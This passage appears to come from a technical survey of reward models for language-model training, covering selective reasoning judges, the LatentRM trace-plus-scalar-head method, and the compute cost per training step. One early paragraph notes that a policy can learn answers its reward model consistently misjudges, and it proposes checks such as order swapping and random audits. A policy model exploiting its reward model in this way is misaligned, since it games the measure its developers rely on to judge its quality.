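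A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If quick judgments choose the worse answer 90% of the time, at least four of five will agree on it in 92% of cases, and the model will not write the long trace that might have corrected the error. This could easily happen in the recipe comparison. Xue and colleagues did not test how often it happens. The risk is probably greater in policy training, because a policy can learn to write answers that the reward model misjudges in every quick judgment, and the reward model would then never write a long trace for those answers.

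A developer could show the answers in both orders across the quick samples, so that a judge that always picks the first answer gives conflicting verdicts, which trigger long reasoning. The developer could also send a random few percent of the unanimous cases for long reasoning and track how often the verdict changes.

### Scalar heads that read the trace

Generated scores are coarse, and a scalar head without a trace has to judge in one step. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a written trace with a scalar head in a model called LatentRM. One language model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, then writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score for each. A second copy, with a scalar head, reads all of this and computes its own score for each answer from its internal state just before the written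 score.

With $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$, numbered from best to worst according to the labels, and scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the model gives the labelled ranking $l$ the probability

$$p_\varphi(l\mid x,y,t)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r_j}}$$

This treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. With two answers it is the Bradley-Terry model. Training maximises

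$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_\theta(t\mid x,y)}\big[\log p_\varphi(l\mid x,y,t)\big]$$

over both the trace writer $\theta$ and the scorer $\varphi$. The ideal target would be the log of the average probability over all traces. The average of the logs is never larger, so raising it pushes up a lower bound on that target, and it is much easier to estimate.

The scorer learns by supervised training on freshly written traces. The trace writer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-probability that the scorer gives to the labelled ranking. Suppose the scorer gives the right ranking a probability of 0.9 with one trace and 0.6 with another. The rewards are −0.11 and −0.51, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.20 and −0.20. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct would be the same for both traces. Because LatentRM's rewards differ, it can learn from groups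 in which every verdict is right.

Lee and colleagues first compared a scalar head with generated scores on the same input text. During one pass through the training data, the scalar head's rankings matched the labels markedly better. The team then trained full models from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and tested them on new data. Kendall's tau, in the first column, is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

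| Reward model | Kendall's tau, held out | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no trace | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trace, then generated scores | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Trace, then scalar head, separate rewards | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On PPE Correctness and the held-out rankings, most of the improvement over generated scores came from adding the scalar head. On RM-Bench, the scalar head added only 0.4 points, and training the two parts towards one goal added another 1.1. With only one run of each model, differences that small could be noise. Ties may explain part of the scalar head's advantage, since generated scores have only one decimal place and PPE Correctness has many answers per prompt.

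The team also trained policies for 100 steps with each reward model. After correcting for length, the policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the plain scalar model, 51.5% against the one trained with generated scores, and 52.0% against the one trained with separate rewards. If these figures pool 200 prompts from each of the five datasets, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so only the first is clearly above 50%.

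A hybrid's trace is harder to use as an explanation because the final score can contradict the text that a person would read. When LatentRM's written scores ranked the answers wrongly, its scalar head often still ranked them correctly, which is good for accuracy.

*Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier hybrid that scores one answer at a time. The model writes a critique and then judges whether the answer is good, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. An objective based on Bradley-Terry trains both the critique and the score. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this method scored 81.6% on maths comparisons, against 77.2% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Giving the Bradley-Terry model critiques from the untrained Llama model raised its score only to 78.1%, so most of the benefit depended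 on training the critiques.

In the same experiments, judges trained with GRPO on verdicts alone did substantially worse than Bradley-Terry models. But these judges had no warm-up, and Feng and colleagues limited traces to 1,000 tokens in their own method. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had a warm-up, scored only 55.0% on the maths comparisons. If the same limit applied to RM-R1, truncated traces could explain part of its low score.

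### The cost of one policy-training step

The following estimate uses the policy-training setup of Liu, Yu and colleagues, with 1,024 prompts per step and eight answers to each, or 8,192 answers to score. It assumes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores one answer at a time and reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, prompt and answer. It also assumes that an A100 GPU reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 2,000. Writing is slower because the model produces tokens one after another, while it can read many at once. These speeds are rough and depend heavily on the software. With $n$ tokens written per answer,

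$$\text{GPU-seconds}=8{,}192\left(\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000}+\frac{n}{2{,}000}\right)$$

| Reward model | Tokens written per answer | GPU-seconds per step | Time on 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0 | 820 | 26 s |
| Short trace | 200 | 1,640 | 51 s |
| Long trace | 982 | 4,840 | 151 s |
| Selective | 628 | 3,390 | 106 s |
| 16 votes over short traces | 3,200 | 13,930 | 435 s |

The selective row assumes five quick judgments of 43 tokens each, plus one long trace for the 42% of answers on which they disagree. This approach saves tokens only if the quick judgments are shorter than about 114 tokens each. At 200 tokens each, the five judgments alone would use more tokens than the long trace they are meant to avoid.

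The long trace costs about six times as much as the discriminative score here. With inputs of 4,000 tokens, the ratio falls to 2.2, because reading the input then makes up more of the total cost. Comparing every pair of answers would raise the cost further.

Judging is only part of a training step. Liu, Yu and colleagues report about 120 hours for 1,200 steps, or six minutes per step, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy can write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the current one, so a step need not take as long as writing and judging combined. If writing the answers took 200 seconds, even the long-trace judge would add almost no delay. The developer would still pay for the judge's GPUs, and the policy would write each batch before learning from the previous one.

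A developer could instead use the compute needed for the long traces to run a discriminative reward model of about 47 billion parameters. None of these studies compared the two at equal compute, so it is unclear which would train the better policy.
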